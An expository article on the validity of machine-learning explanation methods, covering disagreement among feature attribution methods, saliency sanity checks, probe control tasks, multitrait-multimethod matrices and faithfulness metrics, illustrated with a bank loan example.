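Sampling noise probably explains little of this, because Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations barely changed. Chance agreement matters more when comparing datasets. Random scores would give an average rank agreement of 1/7 on COMPAS but only 1/20 on German Credit, so some drop is expected. Feature agreement on COMPAS is also hard to interpret, because Krishna and colleagues often compared the top five of its seven features, and two random top-five lists would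 share 71% of their features on average.

Which methods agreed with each other is more informative than the overall level of agreement. On the two tabular datasets, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Han and colleagues later explained this pattern by proving that SmoothGrad approaches the gradient as its noise shrinks. They found a similar link between Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, which coincide when the path shrinks to a short stretch next to the input.

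The two groups have different estimands, so they can disagree even about a linear model. If a model returns 2x₁ + x₂ and an applicant has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the gradient is (2, 1) and gradient times input is (2, 3). The methods pick different top features, and both are correct. Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods disagree more about complex models because the true explanation is harder to find, but this example has no single true explanation. Much of their experiment therefore tests whether methods with different targets give different results. Only the agreement within each group bears on convergent validity.

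They also ran an online study of how people resolve such conflicts. Each of 25 participants, 13 from academia and 12 from industry, compared five pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions. For each pair of methods, the team had picked the defendant whose explanations had the highest rank correlation, according to the paper's appendix. Even so, participants described the explanations as mostly or completely disagreeing in 68% of responses. When they had to choose one, they often relied on reputation. For instance, 86% of the reasons for preferring Integrated Gradients concerned the paper that introduced it.

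Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them by rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve them. The other two used a measure of how well an explanation fits the model. The paper's widely repeated figure, that 86% had no principled approach, therefore represents 12 of these 14 people. One participant identified the main issue, answering that the choice depended on whether they wanted a comparison with a baseline or the model's immediate local behaviour.

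### How preprocessing changes the reference

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trace much of the disagreement to this difference in targets. They sort methods into four groups:

- methods that measure sensitivity, such as the gradient and SmoothGrad
- methods with a built-in reference, usually zero, such as gradient times input and LRP
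- methods with a reference the user chooses, such as Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT
- methods that average over many references to approximate Shapley values

A simplified version of their example shows why the reference matters. A network returns x₁ + x₂, where x₁ averages 0 across the population and x₂ averages 2. For an input of (1, 2), the contributions are (1, 2) compared with zero and (1, 0) compared with the average, so the second feature is the more important one in the first explanation and irrelevant in the second. Across the whole population, its two sets of scores are x₂ and x₂ − 2, which correlate perfectly. A researcher who correlates one feature's scores across inputs, as psychologists correlate test scores across people, would therefore find complete agreement, even though the two explanations often rank the features differently for the same input.

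Data scientists usually rescale inputs before training a network, which can change the reference without anyone noticing. An input of zero represents the average applicant if they subtract each feature's average, but it still represents an applicant with no income and no balance if they only divide by the largest value. Software that always uses zeros as the reference therefore estimates a different quantity after each kind of rescaling.

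Koenen and Wright tested the consequences on artificial data with known feature effects. They used 12 features whose effects added together, repeated each simulation 200 times, and correlated each feature's scores with its true effects across 1,000 test inputs. Gradient-only methods failed to recover the effects. When the inputs were centred on their averages, most of the other methods agreed, with LRP-αβ the main exception. Without centring, methods that used zero as the reference did worse, particularly when effects were curved. Using the average input as the reference largely corrected this for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

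The methods that measure contributions from an average agreed with one another and with known effects, which is good evidence of their convergent validity. The gradient's failure was specific to that target. In a second simulation, where the task was to separate ten features that mattered from ten that didn't, the gradient was nearly perfect for linear effects, even with little training data.

Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement. This goes somewhat beyond their simulations, which had no correlated features or interactions. Their measure is also unaffected by adding a constant to a feature's scores, although such a constant can change which feature ranks first for a particular applicant. The methods can therefore still disagree about the reasons to give in a refusal letter, and the bank has to state which baseline it used.

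### Stability rankings for chest X-ray models

A conclusion about a model can also depend on the attribution method. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compares heatmaps from three image classifiers before and after fine-tuning, the stage of training that adjusts the whole network. The classifiers were trained to sort chest X-rays into normal scans and four kinds of disease. For each classifier, Elangovan and Ting mainly measured the area highlighted in both maps, divided by the total area highlighted in either. They used only the 2,430 images that all three classifiers got right both before and after fine-tuning, so that changes in accuracy wouldn't affect the result.

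The heatmaps came from two kinds of class activation map. LayerCAM weights each location in a filter's response by the gradient at that location, while Grad-CAM++ combines gradients into a single weight for the whole filter.

| Classifier | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

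InceptionV3 is the most stable model with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting describe this as a reversal, although ResNet50V2 comes last both times. The swap also depends on how they averaged over diseases. They gave rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis, with 4.2% of the test images, received 53% of the total weight. Tuberculosis accounts for InceptionV3's whole lead with LayerCAM. Without the weights, that lead shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, which they call negligible in the appendix. Within individual classes, InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 swap places only for pneumonia.

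The choice of stability measure matters at least as much as the choice of method. When Elangovan and Ting correlated the heatmaps from before and after fine-tuning instead of measuring their overlap, ResNet50V2 ranked as the most stable model with both methods.

Their narrower claim is still well supported. Changing the method reduced InceptionV3's overlap by 17% but DenseNet201's by only about 1%, so "this model's explanations are stable" is incomplete unless it names the method. Otherwise, a developer could report only the more flattering figure. They recommend either testing general claims with at least two methods or limiting the claim to one. Limiting the claim is safer here because they also maintain that LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ have different mathematical objectives. If so, a difference between the two cannot count against either as a measure of its own target.

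### Error, different constructs or several valid answers

When two methods disagree, one of them may contain an error, they may measure different constructs, or the question may have several valid answers. Sarpong and Commey propose checks that help separate these cases. The researcher first confirms that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then compares their references and their rules for absent inputs. The researcher then measures each method's approximation error by running it with much more computation. Disagreement counts as substantive only if it remains after these checks.

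Error is the easiest explanation to confirm, because it shrinks with more samples or disappears when someone fixes the software. Different constructs are the most likely explanation for most of the conflicts that Krishna and colleagues found, since the methods that measure slopes disagreed with those that measure contributions, and the methods had run long enough for their results to settle. We can still learn about the model when methods with different mathematical choices disagree. For example, if the gradient is near zero and Integrated Gradients is large, and both calculations are accurate, the feature's effect has probably levelled off. Sarpong and Commey therefore go a little too far when they claim that disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their mathematical choices.

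Several answers can be valid when the stated target is incomplete. Suppose the bank asks how much income contributed in the network that multiplies income by repayment record, compared with an applicant who has 0 on both. The bank's applicant has 1 on both, so the contributions must add up to 1. If income rises first, the score stays at 0 until repayment record rises, so repayment record gets all the credit. Reversing the order gives it all to income. Integrated Gradients raises both together and gives each 1/2. All three divisions add up to 1, and no experiment on the network can show which is right. The bank has to add a rule for sharing credit to its estimand, and methods that use other rules then have a different target.

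### Averaging and training for consensus

One response to disagreement is to combine the explanations. *Let's Agree to Disagree*, a 2024 study of text summarization, notes that earlier work mostly averaged ranks or selected top features, usually without finding the cause of the disagreement. A newer method, AGREE, weights each explanation by a confidence score based on how well the explanation matches those of neighbouring inputs.

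Averaging makes sense when the methods have the same estimand and independent errors, because the errors partly cancel. It can also work for different estimands if the weights have a meaning. In the product network, Integrated Gradients gave income an attribution of 1/2 with one reference applicant and 0 with another. If these two applicants represent equal halves of the population, the average of 1/4 is income's contribution compared with that population. Some Shapley-based methods average over reference inputs in this way.

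An average over whatever methods a software package contains has no such interpretation. Averaging occlusion's score of 1 for income with Integrated Gradients' score of 1/2 gives 3/4, which is neither the loss from removing income nor income's share of the credit. Adding a third method would change the average, even if it were one of the first two under another name.

Averaging a slope with a contribution is worse, because the result depends on the units. Suppose a bank records income in thousands of dollars, the score rises by 0.01 for every $1,000, and an applicant earns $50,000. The slope is 0.01, the contribution from zero is 0.5, and their average is 0.255. If the bank records income in units of $100,000 instead, the slope becomes 1 and the average 0.75, although the applicant's score stays the same. Averaging ranks does not solve this, since the ranking by slope also depends on the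 units.

Schwarzschild and colleagues instead change the model, adding a term to the training objective that rewards correlation between the gradient and Integrated Gradients. On a dataset of California house prices, this raised the pairwise rank agreement of the two methods from 87% to 96% on new data. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training did not target, rose from 56% to 79%. On another dataset, the added term lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

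The methods probably agree because the training makes the network more nearly linear. If the slope is constant, it equals its average along the path that Integrated Gradients uses. A bank might reasonably prefer such a network, because the choice between these methods would matter less. But the agreement is not evidence about the network the bank would otherwise have used, and it does not show that either method is a better measure than before.

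*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model unchanged and looks for groups of inputs on which the methods agree. In its example, a model contains the term 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is equally often 1 and −1. A method that scores x₁ alone gives it 0, because its positive and negative effects cancel. One that scores x₁ with x₂ already present gives it 3x₁x₂. Among inputs with x₂ = 1, both methods give 3x₁, and among those with x₂ = −1, both give −3x₁. Grouping preserves information that an average would lose. It also changes the comparison, because the methods now fill in absent features only with values from the same group, and a report has to state this.

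### Agreement from a shared bias

Methods can also agree because they have the same fault. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a network that outputs 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ, evaluated at x = 1. The output rises steeply from 0 and then levels off near 1. The contribution of x compared with zero is 0.993, which is exactly what Integrated Gradients returns. The gradient and gradient times input are both only 0.034, and SmoothGrad gives 0.038 if its noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A researcher who wanted the contribution and went with the majority would wrongly conclude that x hardly mattered, because three of the four methods give values near zero.

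LIME and KernelSHAP share a different weakness, because both test the network on artificial inputs that may look nothing like real ones. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack that exploits this, in which a developer trains a model to discriminate against real applicants but not on the artificial inputs. Both methods then produce explanations that hide the discrimination. Their agreement would reassure an auditor, but it would not be evidence of how the model treats real people. The correlation of 0.90 between the two methods on photographs also warrants some caution, because both mask the same image regions and, according to Han and colleagues, differ only in how they weight the masked copies.

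As with psychological tests, agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the methods share little except their target, so a sampled Shapley value is a better check on Integrated Gradients than DeepLIFT is. Comparing the methods on an untrained network is a further check. If two methods agree as closely there as on the trained network, what the network learned cannot explain their agreement. For example, guided backpropagation and Deconvnet can both return something close to the input image, so their pictures may match even when the network has learned nothing.

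## Testing whether methods with different targets can be told apart

Discriminant validity requires a method's scores to change when the property of interest changes. The simplest test uses a null model, which is a network or signal that lacks the property, such as an untrained copy of the bank's network. If a method explains this copy the same way it explains the trained network, the explanation cannot depend on what the network learned. A harder test checks whether the method can distinguish between two properties that the network does have.

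### Saliency maps of randomized networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two tests of this kind. In the first, they replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random ones, layer by layer from the output toward the input, and compared each new saliency map with the original. In the second, they compared the maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. The network trained on shuffled labels reached more than 95% accuracy on its training images by memorizing them, but did no better than chance on new ones.

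The gradient and Grad-CAM, a class activation map, changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation hardly changed when the team randomized the weights, which fits the proof by Nie and colleagues that it roughly recovers the input image. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result of randomizing layers depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the scores. After several blocks of layers were randomized, both maps still showed the outline of a bird, and the absolute values of the scores still correlated with the original ones. With signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021)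 also reports a correlation near zero for Integrated Gradients after randomizing only the last layer.

The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so they score zero in any network, whether or not it is trained. The remaining scores trace the digit whatever the weights are. The weights do determine which scores are positive, so a bank that showed only the size of each score would leave out some of what its network had learned.

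### Criticism of the randomization test

It is tempting to rank methods by how much their maps change, but random noise would win. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show this for the structural similarity index, a common measure of how alike two images are. One factor in the index is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. Unless the maps vary in opposite directions, this factor is smallest when their covariance is zero, as it is for unrelated noise. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look much like noise, so they have an advantage in this test. Rerunning the gradient would not expose the problem, because its scores are perfectly repeatable.

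Randomizing the upper layers also leaves much of the network's computation in place. Suppose the first layer of the bank's network gives zero weight to the balance in March. No change to later layers can make the output depend on that balance, so a correct explanation scores it zero before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues found this pattern in VGG-16, where LRP still gave little relevance to lakes and grass after they randomized everything above the twelfth layer. In ResNet-34, connections that skip layers carried activations past the randomized weights, and the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should also stay partly the same.

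The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes networks trained on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the gradient both highlighted the relevant object, and their maps differed from their maps for a random network, so both methods passed the sanity check. When an image has only one object, a map of the object can look the same as a map of what the network used.

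Binder and colleagues hid parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. On this test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because hiding the outline of an object probably lowers most classifiers' scores. A method that finds outlines can therefore do well on the test without measuring why a particular network chose a particular class.

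The test is more useful for rejecting a method than for recommending one. If a map stays the same after every weight has changed, it cannot explain learned behaviour, but a change in the map may only be noise.

### Comparing a trained network with many random ones

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks, where probes, SAEs and circuit searches have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

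The paper proposes a statistical test. The researcher chooses a statistic, such as the accuracy of a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. They compute it for the trained network and for B randomized copies. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If two of 100 random copies do as well as the trained network, p is 3/101, or about 0.03. With only 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, which is still below 0.05.

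The paper reports three experiments, each with 100 random copies. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, an early language model, but at no layer was their accuracy distinguishable from that on the random copies. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. This does not mean that the other layers lack the information. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn that "terrible" usually appears in bad reviews. Accuracy above guessing reflects both what was already in the input and what the network computed, and only the excess over the random copies is evidence of what the network computed.

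The third experiment used the language model Pythia 160M and a probe for the latitude and longitude of named places. The random copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input, and had random weights only in the layers above. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers increased it slightly. Because the copies kept the trained embeddings, this difference shows that the trained layers added or preserved information about location. If the embeddings had also been randomized, a difference would have shown only that training mattered somewhere in the model.

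*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also makes a broader proposal, which is to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. An explanation e is a simplified stand-in for the network, and its error is

L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

where q is a question drawn from a stated set and D measures the difference between the two answers. For the bank, e could be a weighted sum of the 26 inputs, q could be "What happens to the score if this input changes to the average?", and D could be the squared difference. The researcher then reports the error of the best stand-in, how much the result varies between samples, and whether other stand-ins fit equally well.

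Comparing with random networks addresses only part of this. A circuit can outperform every random copy and still be one of many that fit, as Méloux and colleagues found in their XOR networks. For this reason, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison a low bar.

### Control tasks for probes

Another way to construct a null model is to keep the network and change the probe's task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know whether a successful probe had read parts of speech from the activations or had learned the task from its training labels. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared. The tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing the tag for each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus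 its accuracy on this control task.

The results below are for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest can memorize nearly everything, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations.

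Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer, slightly less than on the first, and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors. But its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the second layer rely less on recognizing individual words.

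Their explanation points to a weakness of the control task, since a probe must recognize each word to memorize its tag, and some activations make this easier than others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. Its method, which prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on such a task, only 19.80 points less than on the real one. This difference is its selectivity, and it was the lowest of the probes compared, which contradicted the paper's other tests.

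Barez and colleagues conclude too much when they take high selectivity to mean that a representation encodes the property, because a control task rules out only the shortcut it imitates. A probe that ignores word identity might still rely on something else that correlates with part of speech, such as a word's position in the sentence.

Researchers can design a control for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the success labels among activations from the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position but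 removes any other relationship between activations and success. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, the average margin was about 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model.

### Alignment maps that fit untrained networks

Probes only read activations. To support the stronger claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm, researchers use an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable in the algorithm. They run the network on two inputs, copy those coordinates from one run into the other, convert the result back into activations and check whether the output changes as it should under the algorithm. The share of cases in which it does is the interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers usually train the map to maximize this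 accuracy, so a flexible enough map might succeed whatever the network has learned.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tested this on sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, which a model must complete with the right name. The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then chooses one. When the map was a neural network, it reached 100% accuracy on untrained Pythia models of every size tested. It was less accurate on fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learned the task. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map fitted it almost perfectly from the start. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own accuracy much more closely, though it was sometimes higher.

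Sutter and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the task. Two of the conditions are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has activations that produce it. Because of these conditions, a map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer and select activations that produce that answer. The map would then be performing the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

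The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, so the evidence about untrained networks comes from the experiments. It also doesn't guarantee that such a map can be learned from limited data. The learned maps failed when the test sentences contained names not seen in training. In another experiment, on a task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, one of three algorithms stayed near 50% even with a flexible map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map being too small.

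Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem but requires assuming that the network stores the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally justify this assumption, though their results seem to support it. A researcher can still check a linear map by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network and by testing the original map on new names. An accuracy of 90% means little if the untrained network also reaches 90%, or if the map works only for the names used to fit it.

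### Building a multitrait-multimethod matrix

Null models can show that a method responds to something the network learned, but not that it distinguishes one learned behaviour from another. Researchers can test whether it does by adapting Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) matrix to circuits.

The researcher first chooses at least two constructs that should differ. In GPT-2 small, these might be each component's influence on completing a sentence with a name and its influence on choosing between singular and plural verbs. The researcher then chooses at least two methods that share as little as possible apart from their target. Each method scores all 144 of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, on both tasks. With two methods, each head gets four scores, and the researcher correlates every pair of scores across the heads. The methods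 should use different prompts, since an unusual sample of shared prompts could make them agree.

Some methods return only a list of heads, so the overlap between lists can replace the correlation, but it needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random lists of 20 heads out of 144 would share about three.

The following numbers are invented. The diagonal contains each score's reliability.

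| | Names, method A | Verbs, method A | Names, method B | Verbs, method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, method A | 0.90 | | | |
| Verbs, method A | 0.65 | 0.90 | | |
| Names, method B | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.80 | |
| Verbs, method B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the matrix to ergonomic assessments, summarizes Campbell and Fiske's criteria. The reliabilities should be the highest values in the table, and they are. The two methods' scores for the same circuit should correlate, and they do, at 0.55 for names and 0.50 for verbs. These correlations should be higher than those between different circuits scored by different methods, which are 0.20 and 0.25. They should also be higher than the correlation between different circuits scored by the same method. Method B meets this requirement, with a correlation of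 0.30, but method A fails it, with 0.65. A further criterion, that the constructs should be related in the same pattern whichever method measures them, can only be tested with at least three circuits.

Method A's scores for names therefore resemble its own scores for verbs more than they resemble method B's scores for names. If the two tasks used many of the same heads, method B's scores should also correlate strongly across tasks, but their correlation is only 0.30. Someone who ran only method A would not see this and might conclude that the tasks share many heads. Noise does not explain the difference between the methods, because correcting for reliability raises method B's correlation only to 0.38, while method A's rises from 0.65 to 0.72. Method A may favour heads with large activations, whatever the task. The researcher could check this by correlating its scores with activation size.

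Subtracting each head's average score before calculating the correlations can change the whole table. *EviDial* (2026), a study of automated depression assessment, compared scores for nine symptoms under five assessment protocols in 560 cases. Scores for the same symptom under different protocols correlated at 0.738 on average, compared with 0.309 for different symptoms under the same protocol. Subtracting each participant's average lowered these correlations to 0.620 and −0.069.

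Part of that fall occurs because subtracting a person's average forces their remaining scores to sum to zero, so a high score on one symptom requires lower scores elsewhere. With only two circuits, subtracting a head's average over both tasks would leave two equal and opposite numbers, and the correlation between tasks would be exactly −1.

Results also depend on which cases are tested. The two original correlations in *EviDial* were 0.840 and 0.512 on the Chinese-language data, but 0.548 and 0.054 on the English-language data. A matrix for one set of heads or prompts may likewise be a poor guide to the results for another.

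### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) reduces the comparison of two constructs to one number:

HTMT = r_AB / √(r_AA × r_BB)

Here r_AB is the average correlation between measures of construct A and measures of construct B. The other two terms are the average correlations among different measures of A and among different measures of B. The result estimates how strongly the constructs themselves correlate. The formula resembles the correction for attenuation, but uses agreement between measures in place of reliability.

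Suppose several measures of a head's influence on names correlate with one another at 0.70, and several measures of its influence on verbs correlate at 0.65. If the measures of names correlate with the measures of verbs at 0.60, then

HTMT = 0.60 / √(0.70 × 0.65) = 0.89

The usual cutoff is 0.85, so this result suggests that the measures do not adequately separate the two kinds of influence, although the 0.60 alone would have looked less worrying.

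However, the ratio can miss method bias. In the matrix for methods A and B, the four correlations between different circuits average 0.35, and the ratio is 0.35 / √(0.55 × 0.50) = 0.67. Leaving out the two correlations between measurements from the same method lowers the ratio to 0.43. Both values are well below the cutoff, even though method A failed one of Campbell and Fiske's criteria, because averaging hides that method's correlation of 0.65 between different circuits. The researcher needs the full matrix to find out which method is biased.

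### A matrix for measures of neurons and SAE items

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, built an MTMM table for measures used to grade explanations. They sampled 100 neurons and 100 SAE items from the middle layer of Pythia 70M, a small language model, and scored them on two constructs, faithfulness and readability. They defined faithfulness as how much the model's output changes when someone alters the unit's activation. Readability is how easily people can understand what the unit responds to.

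They had seven measures of faithfulness. Some removed the unit's direction v from the layer's activations h, which for a linear unit means replacing h with

h − (vᵀh / vᵀv)v

The others made a tiny change along v. The measures also differed in what they recorded, such as the change in the model's loss or in its score for the correct word. Most of the seven readability measures compared the words associated with a unit, assuming that a unit is easier to understand if those words have similar meanings. These were either input words that activated the unit or output words that the unit made more likely.

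Li and colleagues first checked reliability by repeating each measure and by comparing its results across ten batches of text. They required a value of at least 0.9 and dropped four of the 14 measures:

- a readability score that used a language model to describe each unit and predict its activations, because it varied between runs
- two readability measures based on how often words occur together, because they varied between batches
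- a faithfulness measure that recorded the effect of a tiny change on the loss, also because it varied between batches

The remaining faithfulness measures correlated with one another at about 0.5 on average. The correlation was higher when two measures altered the activations in the same way or recorded the same kind of change, which suggests that the shared procedure contributed to their agreement. Faithfulness measures correlated with readability measures at only 0.0 to 0.3. Results were similar in other layers and in GPT-2 small.

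The low correlations between faithfulness and readability fit the claim that these are different constructs, but they are weak evidence for it. The faithfulness measures alter activations and the readability measures compare words, so the difference in method could also explain the low correlations. A full matrix would score both constructs by the same method, which the study does not do. Pooling neurons with SAE items may also have affected the correlations. The SAE items scored higher on every measure, which would make any two measures correlate somewhat even if they were unrelated within each type of unit.

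There is better evidence that readability has two separate parts. Li and colleagues applied the same measures of similarity in meaning to input words and output words, and the scores for the two sides correlated at less than 0.15. They also had three people rate the units. For the best measure, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.70 for input words and 0.80 for output words. When the measure used one side and the people rated the other, the correlations were only 0.24 and 0.23. The measure and the human ratings therefore agree on each part, and both distinguish it from the other.

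Nobody appears to have published a full MTMM study of attribution methods. The bank's researcher could run one if the network returned both a loan score and an interest rate. The constructs would be income's contributions to each output, relative to the average applicant. The researcher could measure both contributions for each applicant with Integrated Gradients and sampled Shapley values. A high correlation between the two contributions would need careful interpretation, because an income far from the average tends to contribute a lot to both outputs. To know what the correlation should be, the researcher could train test networks that use income in deliberately different ways for the two outputs.

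### The limits of fixed cutoffs

For convergent validity, Campbell and Fiske ask only that correlations be "significantly different from zero and sufficiently large", without setting a numerical cutoff (quoted in *Development and Validation of a Scale for Measuring Instructors' Attitudes*, 2010). Later cutoffs are conventions and can give different results. Some researchers allow an HTMT of 0.90 for constructs that theory expects to be closely related. The value of 0.89 would pass under that cutoff but fails at 0.85.

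Sampling error can matter more than the choice between these two cutoffs. If the 0.60 in that example were a single correlation measured on 100 cases, its 95% interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.71. Even if the other two correlations were known exactly, the interval for the HTMT would run from 0.68 to 1.06. Researchers should report this interval as well as whether the estimate exceeds the cutoff.

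What a cutoff means also depends on the type of correlation. Li and colleagues used Kendall's τ in their matrix, which compares how two measures order each pair of units. For normally distributed scores, a τ of 0.5 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.71, so the "moderate" agreement they found between faithfulness measures is stronger than a Pearson correlation of the same size would be. Similarly, whether a measure meets their reliability threshold of 0.9 depends on the amount of text, which they fixed. They note that a larger dataset can make an inconsistent measure more consistent, so some of the measures they dropped might pass with more batches.

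Under another rule, used in *Development and Validation of a Scale for Measuring Instructors' Attitudes*, a construct should account for more of the variance in its own measures, on average, than it shares with the other construct. In Kaufman and colleagues' data, for example, intelligence and achievement share about 69% of their variance, so each would have to account for more than that in its own tests, on average. This rule adapts the standard to the quality of the measures, but it still gives a yes or no answer, when the practical question is how much error substituting one measure for the other would cause.

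If two properties are normally distributed and correlate at 0.85, about 18% of cases are above average on one and below average on the other. A researcher choosing which attention heads to study next could probably accept that much disagreement. But a bank explaining loan refusals could give many applicants the wrong reason if it used income's contribution to the interest rate instead of its contribution to the loan decision.

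## Checking the metrics used to grade the methods

Researchers who propose an attribution method usually support it with a faithfulness score, which is meant to measure how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. The metrics that produce these scores also have both naming errors, since some metrics called faithfulness rank the same explanations differently, and some with different names make nearly the same calculation.

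### Four ways to compute faithfulness

Deletion starts with the real input and replaces its features with filler values, beginning with the feature that the explanation scores highest, and the researcher records the model's output after each replacement. An explanation counts as faithful if the average output is low, because removing the most important features first should make the output fall quickly. The area over the perturbation curve measures the average fall instead, so it ranks explanations of the same input in the same order as deletion does.

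Insertion starts with an input made entirely of filler values and restores the features in the same order. In this test, an attribution counts as faithful if the average output is high.

Faithfulness correlation tests an explanation's scores without ranking the features. The researcher replaces a set of features, records how much the model's output drops, and adds up the explanation's scores for that set. After repeating this for many sets of the same size, they correlate the drops with the sums. In one version, each set contains a single feature.

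These three metrics run the model on partly blanked inputs, which may be unlike anything in its training data, so the output can fall just because the input is strange. To deal with this, remove-and-retrain (ROAR) uses the method being graded to score the pixels in every training image, blanks the highest-scoring ones, and trains a new network of the same design on the altered images. The more accuracy the new network loses, the better the method's result.

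However, ROAR measures whether the remaining inputs contain enough information for some network to learn the task, rather than which inputs the original network used. Suppose the bank's data contain income in two identical columns and its network uses only the first. An explanation that names the first column is correct, but a new network trained with that column blanked loses no accuracy, because it can learn from the copy. ROAR also scores a method across a whole dataset, so it cannot assess the explanation of one refusal.

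### Two explanations in opposite orders

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a loan example that can show how these metrics conflict. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither raises it alone. A missed payment adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. An applicant with all four problems scores 9.5, and a reference applicant with none scores 0.

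Explanation A uses Shapley values, which split the joint effect: 2 for credit history, 2 for credit use, 3 for the missed payment and 2.5 for inquiries. Explanation B gives the fall in risk from correcting each problem alone, which is 4, 4, 3 and 2.5 in the same order.

For A, deletion removes the missed payment first, then inquiries, credit history and credit use. The risk score falls to 6.5, 4, 0 and 0, an average of 2.63. For B, deletion starts with credit history and credit use. Removing the first eliminates their joint effect, so removing the second doesn't lower the risk score further. The risk scores are 5.5, 5.5, 2.5 and 0, an average of 3.38, so A does better on deletion. But faithfulness correlation with single features compares each explanation with the drops in risk score when each feature is removed alone. Those drops are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, exactly the scores B assigns to the features,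 so B does better on that metric.

| Metric | Explanation A | Explanation B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 2.63 | 3.38 | A |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 5.88 | 5.13 | A |
| Faithfulness correlation, one feature at a time | −0.75 | 1.00 | B |
| Faithfulness correlation, two features at a time | 0.45 | −0.34 | A |

The last two rows come from the same metric with one setting changed. A paper that reports "faithfulness correlation" without the set size omits a setting that can reverse its ranking of the methods.

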